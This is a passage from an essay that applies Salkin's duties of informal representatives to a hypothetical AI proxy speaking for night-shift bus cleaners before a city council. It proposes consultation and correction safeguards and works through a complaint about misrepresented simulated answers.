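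Each party is therefore responsible for something, so they might all send Rosa to one another. A shop that sells a faulty kettle refunds the customer and then takes the matter up with the manufacturer. The same arrangement would suit an AI proxy, with the deployer answering the represented group first, whoever was at fault, and then settling the matter with the asker, the software company or the council. Salkin's account doesn't settle how to divide this responsibility, because a human representative normally both speaks and answers for what was said.

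### What the cleaners can ask for

Salkin's "democracy within" duties concern how a representative treats the group. They are to consult its members, be transparent with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. For the bus proxy, they could become five requirements:

- *Notice.* The department puts up a poster on the 3:40, in the languages the cleaners speak, before the first meeting. Salkin thinks transparency sometimes means telling people that there is something to know. If King had not published the details of his private talks with Montgomery's officials, the boycotters might never have heard of them.
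- *Transcripts.* Any cleaner can read what the planner typed, every answer the proxy gave, and the prompt and documents behind it. The department removes details that could identify the cleaners it interviewed. FiftyPlusOne could expose Wedgewood because it had the raw data, and a published summary would have been much less use.
- *Correction.* A cleaner can challenge a statement by phone, anonymously, and get a reply before the council votes. Salkin argues that when a representative can't consult people beforehand because they need to stay hidden, the duty to give them a safe way to complain afterwards becomes stronger.
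- *A veto for the group's organisations.* The cleaners' union can forbid the proxy to speak for its members. If only 30 of the 100 cleaners belong to the union, this shouldn't prevent the others from authorising a proxy of their own. Salkin sees value in a group having several representatives, because they can express its competing views.
- *Withdrawal.* A cleaner can have an interview deleted from the proxy's documents, and the cleaners together can end the project. The old minutes stay in the archive with a note saying that the cleaners have withdrawn their permission.

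The department can't treat an empty complaints inbox as approval. Salkin warns that members of a marginalised group may stay silent because of their position. A representative meets the test for consultation if it has made its best efforts to reach the members it can find. The department knows which bus the cleaners take every night, so its best efforts should go beyond putting an email address on a website.

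Salkin adds that representatives should train competitors who could replace them, so that the group doesn't depend on one person. A software company has little reason to do this, but the city could require it. The city could give the proxy an expiry date and use part of the budget to pay two cleaners to attend daytime meetings.

The "justice without" duties concern what the representative achieves for the group in front of others, including the choice of what to say and whom to address. A proxy with five minutes of the council's attention should raise the unlit stop before the colour of the seats. It should also avoid some audiences. Salkin's example is a representative who rightly avoids alerting the police to a group of homeless people because the police would foreseeably harm them. For the same reason, the department shouldn't let the cleaners' employers question the proxy about who might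 accept lower pay.

A manager could use this second set of duties to excuse ignoring the first, arguing that a quick deal is good for the cleaners. Salkin names three things that can justify giving the "democracy within" duties less weight: the group has authorised the representative, it has other ways to be heard, or, rarely, its need is desperate. The first two would have to be true of the cleaners' actual situation, not just the manager's opinion of it. Desperate need is hard to claim for a timetable, because the council can wait a week while someone rings the cleaners.

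### Working through a complaint

In an outline of her book, Salkin sorts the legitimate complaints of represented people into 12 types, which fall under content, procedure and power. This is one way to apply them to the night bus:

| Type of complaint | Example |
|---|---|
| *Content:* bad consequences | The later bus makes a cleaner miss the start of her second job |
| *Content:* misdescription | The minutes record that the cleaners accept a change most of them oppose |
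| *Content:* expressive wrong | The proxy uses broken English to sound like a cleaner |
| *Procedure:* wrong channels | The department takes the proxy to the council while the union is negotiating with the bus company |
| *Procedure:* partiality | The proxy speaks up for office cleaners and neglects hospital cleaners |
| *Procedure:* in confidence | The proxy repeats something a cleaner told the interviewer privately |
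| *Procedure:* heed the call | The cleaners ask the department to raise their concerns, and it doesn't respond |
| *Procedure:* failure to consult | Nobody asks a cleaner before the meeting |
| *Power:* occlusion | The newspaper writes about the clever software and ignores the bus |
| *Power:* displacement | The chair turns a cleaner away because the council has "heard from" cleaners |
| *Power:* concession | A simulated "ten past four would be all right" becomes the starting point for negotiations |
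| *Power:* missed opportunity | The proxy has the council's attention and never mentions the unlit stop |

Suppose Rosa rings the department and says, "I never agreed to a 4:10." The officer responsible for the proxy opens the log. The transport manager had asked five simulated cleaners about the change. Four said they needed the 3:40, and one said the 4:10 would be all right. The manager put only the answer accepting the 4:10 on a slide, and the planner read it out.

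Rosa has made one complaint, but working through the checklist reveals three, and each needs its own remedy. The *misdescription* is the easiest to correct. At the next meeting, the officer reads a correction that includes the results of the interviews with real cleaners. The clerk amends the minutes, and the department asks the newspaper to report the change.

The council voted without hearing from a cleaner, and correcting the minutes doesn't fix that. The council has to suspend the change, ask the cleaners about the 4:10 and vote again. If the bus has already moved, the council should restore the 3:40 in the meantime so that the cleaners don't suffer for the delay.

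The concession is harder to undo, because the councillors will remember the 4:10 even after an apology. The chair can state that no cleaner made an offer and restart the discussion from the present timetable, but the council may still expect the cleaners to accept a later bus in return for lights at the stop.

The manager answers for the misleading slide, the department for software that let someone copy one reply without the other four, and the councillors for not asking whether any real cleaner agreed. Rosa doesn't have to pursue all of them, because the officer gives her one written reply that explains what went wrong, who will fix it and by when.

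The cleaners might decide at a union meeting that a 4:10 bus with lights at the stop suits them after all. Salkin calls this later approval *ratification*. It could settle the timetable, but the department would still have been wrong to claim the cleaners' agreement before they gave it, and would still owe them the correction.

Salkin thinks a representative can dismiss a complaint that doesn't correspond to any duty owed to the group. Suppose a cleaner objects because the department's report mentions the 25 cleaners who could manage with a later bus. If the interviewer promised to keep those answers private, the cleaner is right and the department should remove them. If the cleaners agreed to publication and the figure is accurate, the department can keep it, but should explain why to the cleaner who objected.
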